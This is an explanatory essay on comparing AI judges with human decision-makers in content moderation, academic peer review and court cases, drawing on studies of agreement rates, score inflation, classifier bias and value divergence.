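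Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a balanced set of 24,000 cases and treated the last recorded action as correct. The models received the community's description, its rules and the comment, but not the conversation around it. The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages performance on removals and approvals. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that people had settled without a dispute and 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed. Guessing would score about 0.5 if removals and approvals were equally common, so the model did hardly better than chance on the disputed cases.

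In disputed cases, Llama 70B matched moderators' decisions slightly more often when they removed a comment than when they approved one. Under the formula that Alipour and colleagues fitted, the model would match roughly 53% of removals and 49% of approvals in an average community. This suggests a slight lean towards removal, but they measured it for only one model, which had trouble interpreting the cases.

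The clarity of the text and the community both had larger effects. The expected match rate ranged from about 46% to 60% across typical communities, so an average for the whole site would be inaccurate for many of them. Most of the 24 communities were political or controversial, and all had chosen to publish their logs, so other parts of Reddit may differ.

The last action isn't necessarily the right one either. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been in the role 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It could also mean that senior moderators use their authority to impose their preferences, in which case a model that matched the final decisions would reproduce those preferences.

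### Users, professionals and an AI filter

The same AI judge would look quite different if a platform compared it with its users instead of its moderators. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, took ten real comments from the news site AOL and compared the judgments of 863 registered users, the site's AI filter and the professional moderators who made the final decisions. The comments included personal attacks, hate speech and private information.

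| Judge | Comments published | Agreement with users | Kappa with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% | | |
| AI filter | 70% | 65% | 0.19 |
| Professionals | 50% | 54% | 0.09 |

The users agreed more with the AI filter than with the professionals, although neither kappa is high. An auditor would find the filter too lenient when comparing it with the professionals, but about right in overall strictness when comparing it with the users.

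Barnoy also collected the users' reasons, which help separate differences in perception from differences in priorities. In 38% of their decisions to keep a comment, users said it wasn't toxic. They may have missed something, or they may define toxicity more narrowly than the site does. In another 35%, they said the comment was toxic but not enough to justify removing it. These users saw the same problem a stricter moderator would see but set a higher bar for removal, which is the pattern a difference in values would produce. In a further 8%, they cited free speech.

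The AI filter's leniency is harder to interpret. A professional moderator still checked the comments it chose to publish, so it could safely let more through than a judge whose decision was final. Users also saw the comments without the surrounding discussion. There were only ten comments, two from each category, so a different selection might have reversed the ranking.

### The same sentences in seven systems

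A platform that buys its moderation system from an AI company also adopts that system's standard for hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania ran a factorial audit of seven systems. They combined the names of 125 groups with standard hateful phrases and calls to action, then added neutral and positive sentences, for a total of more than 1.3 million sentences. They deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so each model had to apply its own.

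The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. These averages aren't good evidence that Mistral is stricter, because some of the scores measure confidence that a sentence is hateful and others measure severity. It is safer to compare how a single system scores the same phrases about different groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
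|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Google Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

OpenAI's moderation service distinguished much more sharply between the two targets than the other systems did. Mistral's scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to differ. Whether a platform should protect a religious group more than a political one is a question of values, and many platforms give religion special protection. A platform that switched from one service to another could therefore change its policy on political insults without editing its rules.

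Some of the positive sentences were conflict cases, because they used a slur to say something kind about a group. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless, while the other systems seemed to give priority to the meaning of the whole sentence. Both approaches are defensible, because a strict rule on slurs spares people from seeing them but also silences members of a group who use the word about themselves.

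All these systems are now old. Fasching and Lelkes's audit shows that the systems disagreed with one another, but it didn't compare them with people, so it doesn't show which was closest to any platform's moderators.

### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The European Union requires platforms to publish some of the figures that would help settle the argument about Meta. Under Article 15 of its Digital Services Act, most platforms must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. They have had to do so at least once a year since February 2024, according to the European Commission. Article 42 also requires the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to break these indicators down by official EU language. Those figures could be used to test the employees' claim for Polish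 or Greek, but not for Turkish or Swahili.

Article 15 doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that platforms should publish two numbers. *Precision* is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, so it is low when a platform removes too much legitimate speech. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed, so it is low when too much harmful content stays up.

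These numbers would resolve the ambiguity in Meta's statement. In the invented example, the human reviewers have a precision of 7,000 / 8,000, or 87.5%. The AI system's precision rises to 89.8% if Meta counts only wrong removals as mistakes, and falls to 86.7% if it counts every error. Recall rises from 70% to 77% in both cases. Davy doubts the basic reports will ever include precision and recall, but thinks closer scrutiny of the largest platforms might reveal them. Measuring recall also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to search for violations among the posts the system left up.

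Outsiders need a way to check what platforms publish. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded transparency reports as public relations, and describes the independent audits required by Article 37 as one of the Act's most significant responses to this criticism. Platforms must also send a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) checks Instagram's disclosures for consistency and treats contradictions as possible signs of misreporting. Consistent disclosures would not show whether Instagram removes too much or too little.

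### Reasons for hard cases

In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) argues that accuracy is the wrong goal for hard cases, because an error rate requires an agreed right answer. Even US Supreme Court justices often disagree about speech. Of the 43 free speech cases the court decided in the 20 years to June 2024, 26 had dissenting opinions.

A case can be hard because the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict, or the wording of a rule defeats its purpose. Facebook once removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it because of its historical importance. Its rule against child nudity conflicted with its commitment to public debate. Huang thinks a platform earns acceptance for decisions like this by giving good reasons and letting the people affected take part, for example through appeals. In easy cases, the priorities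 are accuracy, speed and openness.

Huang is right that a single correct label can misrepresent a real conflict of values. But the proposal depends on sorting hard cases from easy ones, which Huang admits may be difficult. If an AI system does the sorting, it may treat a conflict of values as an easy violation, and then the post's author will never get a proper explanation. Some hard cases also have right answers that are just difficult to find. "Cheesehead" is an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan and an old insult for a Dutch person. Its meaning in a post depends on who is speaking to whom, and a moderator who knows that can still get the meaning right or wrong.

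A system's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its decision, as with the models whose explanations never mentioned the date labels that had changed their choices. Decisions can also form an unfair pattern even when there is a good reason for each one. Huang recognises this problem for accuracy, noting that a system with an error rate of 0.01% would still be worrying if nearly all its errors affected one minority. The problem also applies to explanations, because a platform could give a persuasive reason every time it removed a borderline post by one party's supporters and every time it kept one up by the other party's supporters.

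An auditor can look for such a pattern by comparing how often the AI judge and human moderators remove borderline posts by each party's supporters. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer in any single case.

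## Peer review by AI and by people

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, posts submissions online with their reviews, scores and final decisions, including the papers it rejects. Researchers can therefore have an AI judge review the same papers and compare the results. They can't do this with most of the posts that Meta removes, because outsiders can't see them.

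A reviewer has to weigh how original and important a paper is against how carefully its authors tested their claims.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

In the second half of 2025, the AAAI-26 conference gave every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review, 22,977 in all. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The model examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then drafted a review and criticised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

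Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences are below, with a minus sign where AI reviews did worse.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
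| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. In the written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

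The survey drew 5,834 responses, but it was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Only 2,009 responses concerned AI reviews, so at most 9% of the AI reviews received a rating. Committee members gave 71% of the ratings of AI reviews but only 35% of the ratings of human reviews, so the pooled differences partly reflect who gave the ratings. Authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. They may have found the detailed suggestions useful, or resented the human reviews, whose scores could get their papers rejected.

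Because the AI reviews made no recommendations, the pilot can't show how GPT-5 would have weighed one quality against another. The complaint about minor issues may mean that GPT-5 weighs problems differently from people, or only that a system built to check everything produces long lists.

### Three models and 300 papers

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked three models to review and score ICLR submissions. ICLR presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for talks, called orals. In 2026 it chose 224 orals from more than 13,000 submissions. The researchers gave the models 100 orals, 100 posters on similar topics and 100 rejected papers, along with ICLR's own guidance for reviewers. On the scoring scale, 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

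| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones. None separated orals from posters, although the human scores clearly did.

The comparison favours people in two ways. Each human figure is based on the average of several reviewers' scores for a paper, while each model gave one score from only six possible values, which could easily hide a small difference. The human scores also helped ICLR decide which papers became orals, so they were almost bound to match that decision. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez warn that their result doesn't prove the models can't recognise excellent work.

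A finer scoring scale may pick up a faint difference between orals and posters. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026), who founded the commercial reviewing system AIPR, tested it on a sample of 300 ICLR 2026 papers. AIPR's average score out of 100 rose from rejected papers to posters to orals. Much of that trend comes from the gap between rejected and accepted papers. Among accepted papers alone, the published score bands show that orals made up 28 of the 69 papers in the top band (41%) and 22 of the 81 below it (27%), a difference that could be due to chance.

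The written criticisms differed too. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses listed in all the reviews into 14 themes. The models' reviews more often cited a lack of comparisons with baselines (the existing methods a new one has to beat), while people's reviews more often cited computational cost.

### Inflated scores

Several other researchers also found in 2026 that AI reviewers score generously, as Gemini did. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had two models review 60 ICLR papers. The average score was 7.3 out of 10 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.3 from people. The prompt told the models to keep "incredibly high standards", so telling a model to be strict isn't enough to make it strict.

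*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) found similar inflation on 50 ICLR papers, but showed that it can have quite different causes.

| Reviewer | Average for accepted papers | Average for rejected papers | Correlation with average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 3.7 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0 | 8.0 | −0.01 |

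GPT-5 ranked papers much as people did but was far more lenient. Its average score for rejected papers was above ICLR's acceptance threshold. A conference could correct much of this leniency by raising the cutoff for GPT-5's scores. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout lacked competence, or at least failed to use the scale. They gave nearly every paper about 8, so no cutoff would make their scores useful.

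Inflation isn't universal. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about as strict as people on rejected papers and posters, and stricter on orals.

Self-preference also seems to be smaller when a person submits the review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine learning conferences. At ICLR, reviewers who appeared to have used AI gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and gave papers written with AI help 0.63 points more. This apparent self-preference, which resembles what researchers found in résumé screening, disappeared once Sharma and colleagues accounted for the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not AI had helped write them, and papers written with AI help were more often weak.

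When the researchers had models write entire reviews, the scores were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones. People who used AI had evidently corrected much of this. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, also found a modest gap in scores among reviews that ICLR received. They report in the abstract that AI-written reviews scored a full point higher, but the averages in the paper are 4.43 and 4.13.

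### Agreement among AI reviewers

Baumann and colleagues also measured how closely reviewers' scores for the same papers matched.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 and a person | 0.26 |
| Two people | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a person | 0.12 |

These figures come from only 60 papers, but the correlation between people was also low across all of ICLR 2026, at 0.18. GPT-5.1 easily passes the test of agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other, even though it scored papers three points higher on average. GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 is higher partly because Fichtl and colleagues compared its scores with the average of several people's scores, which cancels out some of the individual noise.

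The two models might agree because both recognise good papers more reliably than people do, or because they share mistakes and preferences. Acceptance decisions offer some evidence. On 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-written reviews, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average AI score. Part of the gap exists because many papers had only one AI-written review. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.80 and 0.75. The decisions relied on the reviews, so they can't show which reviewers were right about quality.

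Shared mistakes matter because a conference averages its reviewers' opinions. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are scattered and partly cancel out, while the errors of similar models don't. A standard formula shows how much difference this makes:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Here n is the number of reviewers, σ² is the variance of one reviewer's error, and ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' errors. If errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the error variance to a quarter of one reviewer's. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 63%, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below half. We don't know ρ for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because their correlation of 0.49 is between scores rather than errors, and some of it must come from both models recognising real differences in quality.

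A shared priority has a similar effect. Suppose a conference has 500 borderline papers that are original but thinly tested and 500 that are thorough but unoriginal. Three people vote on each paper. Half of all reviewers favour originality and half favour thoroughness, so every paper has an even chance of acceptance, and about 250 of each kind get in.

Now suppose an AI reviewer that always favours thoroughness has one of the three votes. A thorough paper then needs the support of only one of the two people, which it gets 75% of the time. An original paper needs the support of both, which it gets 25% of the time. The conference accepts about 375 thorough papers and 125 original ones.

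The total is still 500, and an agreement score wouldn't reveal the change, just as it didn't for the AI judge that refused every borderline loan. Authors lose out by bad luck when the reviewers are human, but those who lose out under the AI reviewer are mostly the ones who tried something new. They would face the same preference at any other conference that used the same AI reviewer.

### What the reviews discuss

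The topics reviewers raise give some idea of their priorities. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the strengths and weaknesses listed in human and AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026, where about 21% of reviews were AI-written or heavily edited by AI. The AI-written reviews put less emphasis on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility, scalability and practical use. Reviewers who hand the job to a model may have different priorities from other reviewers, so the difference may not come entirely from the model.

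Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Imitation* by generating reviews themselves. People's criticisms concentrated on clarity and novelty, while those from GPT-5.1 and the researchers' own reviewing system concentrated on validity, meaning whether the methods and results are sound. Fichtl and colleagues found that people more often asked authors for clarification, while the models more often suggested further experiments or analyses.

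These findings are fairly consistent, with one exception. In one comparison, AI-written reviews emphasized scalability more, but in another, people complained more about the amount of computation required. The two concerns are similar, so the result may depend on how researchers sort the comments.

Teo and colleagues gave several models the same prompt and measured how far the mix of topics in each model's criticisms was from human reviewers' mix, with 0 meaning identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.09 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.49. A conference could therefore change which faults its reviews emphasise just by switching models.

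Counting how often reviews mention a topic doesn't show how much that topic affects the verdict. A reviewer could mention missing baselines in every review but rarely lower a score because of them.

### Values, perception or instructions

AI reviewers might emphasise different things because they have different priorities, because they are worse at recognising what is significant, or because they were instructed to.

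The evidence is strongest for weaker perception. Biswas and colleagues used a model to create 783 edited versions of published papers, each with one planted flaw, then checked whether the AAAI-26 system's reviews mentioned the flaw. The reviews caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in significance. In *NovBench* (2026), GPT-4o and a specialised reviewing model usually identified a paper's main contribution but often missed others when the paper had several. Georgantas reports that AIPR's most serious errors were high scores for weak papers, often competent-looking ones that people had rejected for contributing too little.

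*PRISM* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its novelty measure differed significantly between reviews of accepted and rejected papers when people wrote the reviews, but not when any of five AI systems did. However, the difference was only 0.051 for the human reviews, compared with 0.021 to 0.037 for the AI reviews.

Perception can't be the whole explanation, because the stage of the AAAI-26 system that looked only at significance caught 53% of the planted significance flaws, and some of these were then left out of the final review. This didn't happen overall with the other four criteria. GPT-5 may give significance less weight when it has to choose what to include. But its instructions could also explain the omissions. They asked for a "factual, objective review" and told it to remove unsupported claims, and a judgement about importance is hard to support with facts.

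Instructions clearly affect which flaws a model detects. With one general prompt and no separate stages, the reviews caught only 26% of the significance flaws. But instructions don't explain every difference between reviews. The models in the 300-paper comparison followed guidance that ICLR wrote for people but still raised different criticisms, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed sharply when given the same prompt. Even detailed instructions about priorities may change a verdict less than expected. AIPR's rubric gives novelty and applicability twice the weight of rigour, yet a one-paragraph prompt to the same model separated accepted from rejected papers almost as well, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.87.

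That leaves the emphasis on validity over novelty as the best candidate for a difference in values, though still a weak one. A reviewer can check much of a paper's validity from the text alone, but judging novelty requires knowing what other people have done. A model that was unsure whether a paper was novel might therefore write about its validity instead.

### An experiment with edited papers

A factorial audit could separate these explanations, though none of these studies included one. Researchers would make four versions of each paper in a set, varying novelty and thoroughness independently. To lower novelty, they could describe an earlier method that already did most of the same thing. To lower thoroughness, they could remove datasets and comparisons. All reviewers would get the same short summary of earlier work, and the models would have no web search, so that outside knowledge couldn't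 offset the edits.

The edits have to be consistent throughout each paper. Teo and colleagues had a model map each paper's claims and the evidence behind them, then used the map to plant contradictions at different distances from the main claim. Researchers could use such a map to find every passage that an edit affects. People should also check the results, because raters found that 34% of Teo and colleagues' contradictions didn't fit the sentences around them.

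Suppose the average scores came out like this.

| Version | People | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither novel nor thorough | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Novel only | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Thorough only | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Both | 6.0 | 7.5 |

On average, novelty adds 2 points to people's scores and 0.5 to the AI reviewer's, while thoroughness adds 1 point to both. When the choice is between a novel paper and a thorough one, people prefer the novel paper and the AI reviewer prefers the thorough one. The AI reviewer's inflated scores don't affect this result.

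The AI reviewer may value novelty as much as people do but often fail to recognise it, like the loan officer who misread rent records. To check, researchers would also have to ask it in a separate conversation which of two versions is more novel, as *JudgeProfile* did with other attributes. If the AI reviewer usually answers correctly, failure to recognise novelty isn't the explanation.

To test the effect of guidance, the researchers would randomly assign both people and models to one of three versions. The first would contain only the conference's usual guidance, the second would add that novelty matters more, and the third would add that thoroughness matters more. If an AI reviewer recognises novelty but still gives it less weight than people do under the same guidance, the most likely explanation is a difference in values. If the gap closes when the guidance states a priority, the conference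 can fix the problem by stating its own, provided its committee can agree on one.

Reviewers should also estimate how likely each paper's results are to hold up and how much other researchers will use them. A reviewer who expects most thinly tested findings to fail could prefer thorough papers without caring any less about novelty.

The human reviews would be the expensive part of the experiment because people's scores vary so much. ICLR scores in Fichtl and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so measuring the effect of novelty to within half a point would take about 220 human reviews, or one for each version of 55 papers. Each person should see only one version of a paper, since anyone who saw two would quickly work out what the experiment was about.

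## When a difference from human judgment is not a fault

Suppose the experiment with edited papers showed that an AI reviewer recognises novelty as well as people do but gives it less weight. The conference would have found a value divergence, but it would still have to decide whether to correct the reviewer.

1. An institution may set its own tradeoffs.
2. The decisions of its people reveal those tradeoffs.
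3. An AI judge that sees and predicts the same things but decides differently is applying other tradeoffs.
4. An AI judge should apply the institution's tradeoffs, so this one is faulty.

This argument is convenient for auditors, who can look up what people decided without working out what they should have decided. But some institutions aren't free to set their own tradeoffs, and past decisions reflect many things besides tradeoffs.

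### Who may set the tradeoff

A bank can decide how many good borrowers it will turn away to avoid one default, as long as it obeys the law. An AI judge that ignored foreign-worker status would rightly depart from the German bank's old ratings.

Court judges have much less freedom. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) argue in *Human Realignment* that judges have to apply choices made by the legislature, or by earlier courts where precedent is binding. If a whole court has drifted away from a statute, its decisions reflect what its judges want, although the choice belonged to the legislature. An AI judge that disagrees with such a court may be following the law.

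### What past decisions contain

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) lists irrelevant influences that researchers have reported in legal decisions. Israeli parole boards ruled favourably about 65% of the time just after a food break and almost never just before the next one. Rolling rigged dice changed the sentences people proposed. In another study, favourable decisions fell by 6.55% when the temperature rose by 10°F. Other researchers dispute some of these findings, particularly the parole study, but no court would want an AI judge to copy such effects.

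*Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* raises the possibility that irrelevant features have more influence when a court judge has weak preferences and so loses little by departing from the best legal outcome. Weak preferences are likely in close cases, which auditors need in order to infer a cost ratio or criterion weights. The most informative decisions about a court judge's values may therefore also be the ones that irrelevant features, such as lunch and the weather, affect most.

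Averaging many people's decisions removes some of this noise. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses court judges' average sentence as its benchmark, though it notes that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model it tested was closer to that average than the court judges were. The paper interprets this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

That inference is risky. Suppose court judges' sentences for burglary follow a bell curve with an average of 24 months and a standard deviation of 8 months. Their sentences then differ from the 24-month benchmark by 6.4 months on average. An AI judge that always gives 30 months differs from it by only 6, so it counts as more accurate, even though it adds a quarter to the average burglar's sentence.

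### A war crimes appeal

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have run two experiments in which language models decided cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

The first case is an experiment in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn 2016), which gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. It was a small factorial audit with two features. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and a weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

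The professors were wrong about the court judges. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
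|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| Law students | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

With about 15 court judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error is up to 35 percentage points either way, so the precedent could have influenced the court judges somewhat without the experiment detecting it. The effect of sympathy is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

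Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the court judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post which Claude drafted and they edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This suggests that it identified those facts but gave them no weight, which is consistent with its values differing from the judges'.

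Later evidence casts doubt on the post's conclusion that this strictness is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including court judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just, while people balanced the two.

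The models could therefore apply either standard, but they didn't combine them as people do. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what court judges would do, made them somewhat less strict, but they were still far stricter than people.

### A car accident in another state

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), uses a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In the 2022 study, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide the case. They had to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to the accident. The choice mattered because one of the two laws capped the damages.

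Wyoming's *rule* for such cases is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's *standard* is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A standard leaves more to the court judge's discretion. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party was more sympathetic.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every case. The court judges reached it in 52% of cases, about what they would get by choosing between the two states at random. Klerman and Spamann had found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the court judges at all. In a 2021 version of their paper, they reported that many of the judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a balanced experiment, someone who always awarded full compensation would be right in about half the cases without consulting the law.

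### Error or justified discretion

One reading of these experiments is that the court judges got the law wrong and the models got it right. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the court judges in the accident case were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors. If so, part of the gap is a difference in competence, and copying the court judges would make the models worse.

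The other reading is that experienced judges know when applying the law strictly would be unjust. Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o decided like law students, whom few people would want as judges. *Silicon Formalism* also warns that when the law sets only a standard, a decision it counts as an error may be a legitimate use of discretion.

The comparison with students is weaker than it seems, because federal judges could be much better than students overall and still be worse at keeping sympathy out of a legal question. Similarly, experienced drivers can drive better than learners overall and still check their mirrors less often.

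The accident case allows a better test. If the court judges were using legal discretion, they should have departed from the law mainly in South Dakota, where they had a standard to apply. They did follow the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a summary written for Lutzi (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann report that court judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to use the older place-of-accident rule instead, which looks more like habit than a careful use of discretion.

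Klerman and Spamann found no bias towards the more sympathetic party, but some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. The court judges may have cared about compensating injured people, which is a respectable value, but a judge bound by a clear rule isn't entitled to override it for that reason. The bias in the accident case is therefore better read as error, at least for the cases under Wyoming's rule.

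The war crimes appeal is harder to classify. The precedent was weak, so the court judges could reasonably give it little weight. Their response to the defendant's character is harder to defend. They didn't mention being influenced by it, which suggests that they either didn't notice the influence or didn't think they could justify it in writing.

Posner calls the reasoning in published opinions the "official story" of law and contrasts it with how courts actually decide. A model trained on opinions that never mention sympathy could easily learn to ignore it. Its decisions would then fit the reasoning court judges publish more closely than the decisions they actually make.

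The two experiments also gave different results for the court judges. Sympathy had a large effect in the first and no detectable effect in the second, which had nearly twice as many participants. An auditor who wanted an AI judge to weigh sympathy as federal judges do would get a different target from each experiment.

### Four possible references

An auditor who reports a value divergence has to name the reference, because each kind supports a different conclusion.

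| Reference | What a gap shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | The AI judge would change current practice | Whether current practice is right |
| Written policy | The AI judge breaks the institution's instructions | Any tradeoff the policy doesn't settle |
| Law | The AI judge decides unlawfully | Which lawful tradeoff is best |
| Considered judgment of those affected | People who live with the decisions would reject the tradeoff | Whether the institution has to follow them |

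The AI judge that refused the carpenter a loan would get a different result under each of four standards. It is stricter than the loan officer. The bank's policy sets no cutoff, so the AI judge's 10% cutoff doesn't violate it. The cutoff is also lawful in itself, though the AI judge would break the law if it applied a stricter one to women. If the bank showed small-business owners and savers the expected losses and gave them time to discuss them, they might settle on 15%. The bank could still keep the 10% cutoff, but it couldn't claim that the people affected supported it.

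Past decisions are the easiest of these references to obtain, but they need careful interpretation even when used only to describe practice. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with a US appeals court on whether legal texts in eight cases were ambiguous. The model and the court disagreed in half the cases, the rate expected if the model had guessed with both answers equally likely. Eight cases are too few to show whether the model applied a different standard of ambiguity or just read the texts badly.

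Scher notes that earlier studies of this kind used survey answers as their benchmark. A model could match those answers and still differ from the courts.

Survey answers also fall short of considered judgment. Engel and colleagues drew part of their human benchmark from a website where visitors click through absurd moral dilemmas. Even if people had thought carefully, a popular answer could be unlawful. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to protect people in a building. It held that human dignity forbids the state to weigh lives against each other, and a majority in favour of shooting wouldn't have changed that.

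When two references conflict, an auditor shouldn't average them. The law limits what a policy may require, and a lawful policy normally overrides the habits of the institution's staff. The views of the people affected are a reason to change the policy within the law, but whoever is responsible for the policy must decide whether to change it.

### Asking a language model what the law means

An auditor who uses the law as the reference first has to know what the law requires. Some court judges have begun to ask language models about this. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", US appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that models might help establish the ordinary meaning of such words. Supporters hope this would leave less room for court judges' own preferences.

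Pruss and Allen (2025) reject that hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, even for a model that predicts public opinion well. Their first objection is that someone still has to choose the relevant context, because no survey can determine which reading of a rule to use. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, a pushchair might count as a vehicle under a dictionary definition but not under a reading based on the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

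Pruss and Allen also give a real example. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Supreme Court justices who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 law against sex discrimination disagreed about whether it protects gay and transgender workers.

Pruss and Allen accept that decisions might become more consistent if every court used the same model and prompt, but they object that the subjective choices would then move to the developers, where they are harder to see. Their other objection is about legitimacy. Even a perfect prediction of what most people think a law means would replace a court's ruling with a kind of opinion poll, including whatever prejudices the public has.

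Coan and Surden make a related argument in Lawfare, rejecting the idea that language models could interpret the US constitution without human subjectivity. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises the experiments that supporters cite. In a post on The Laboratorium, one of the paper's co-authors calls the results of those experiments "brittle and arbitrary".

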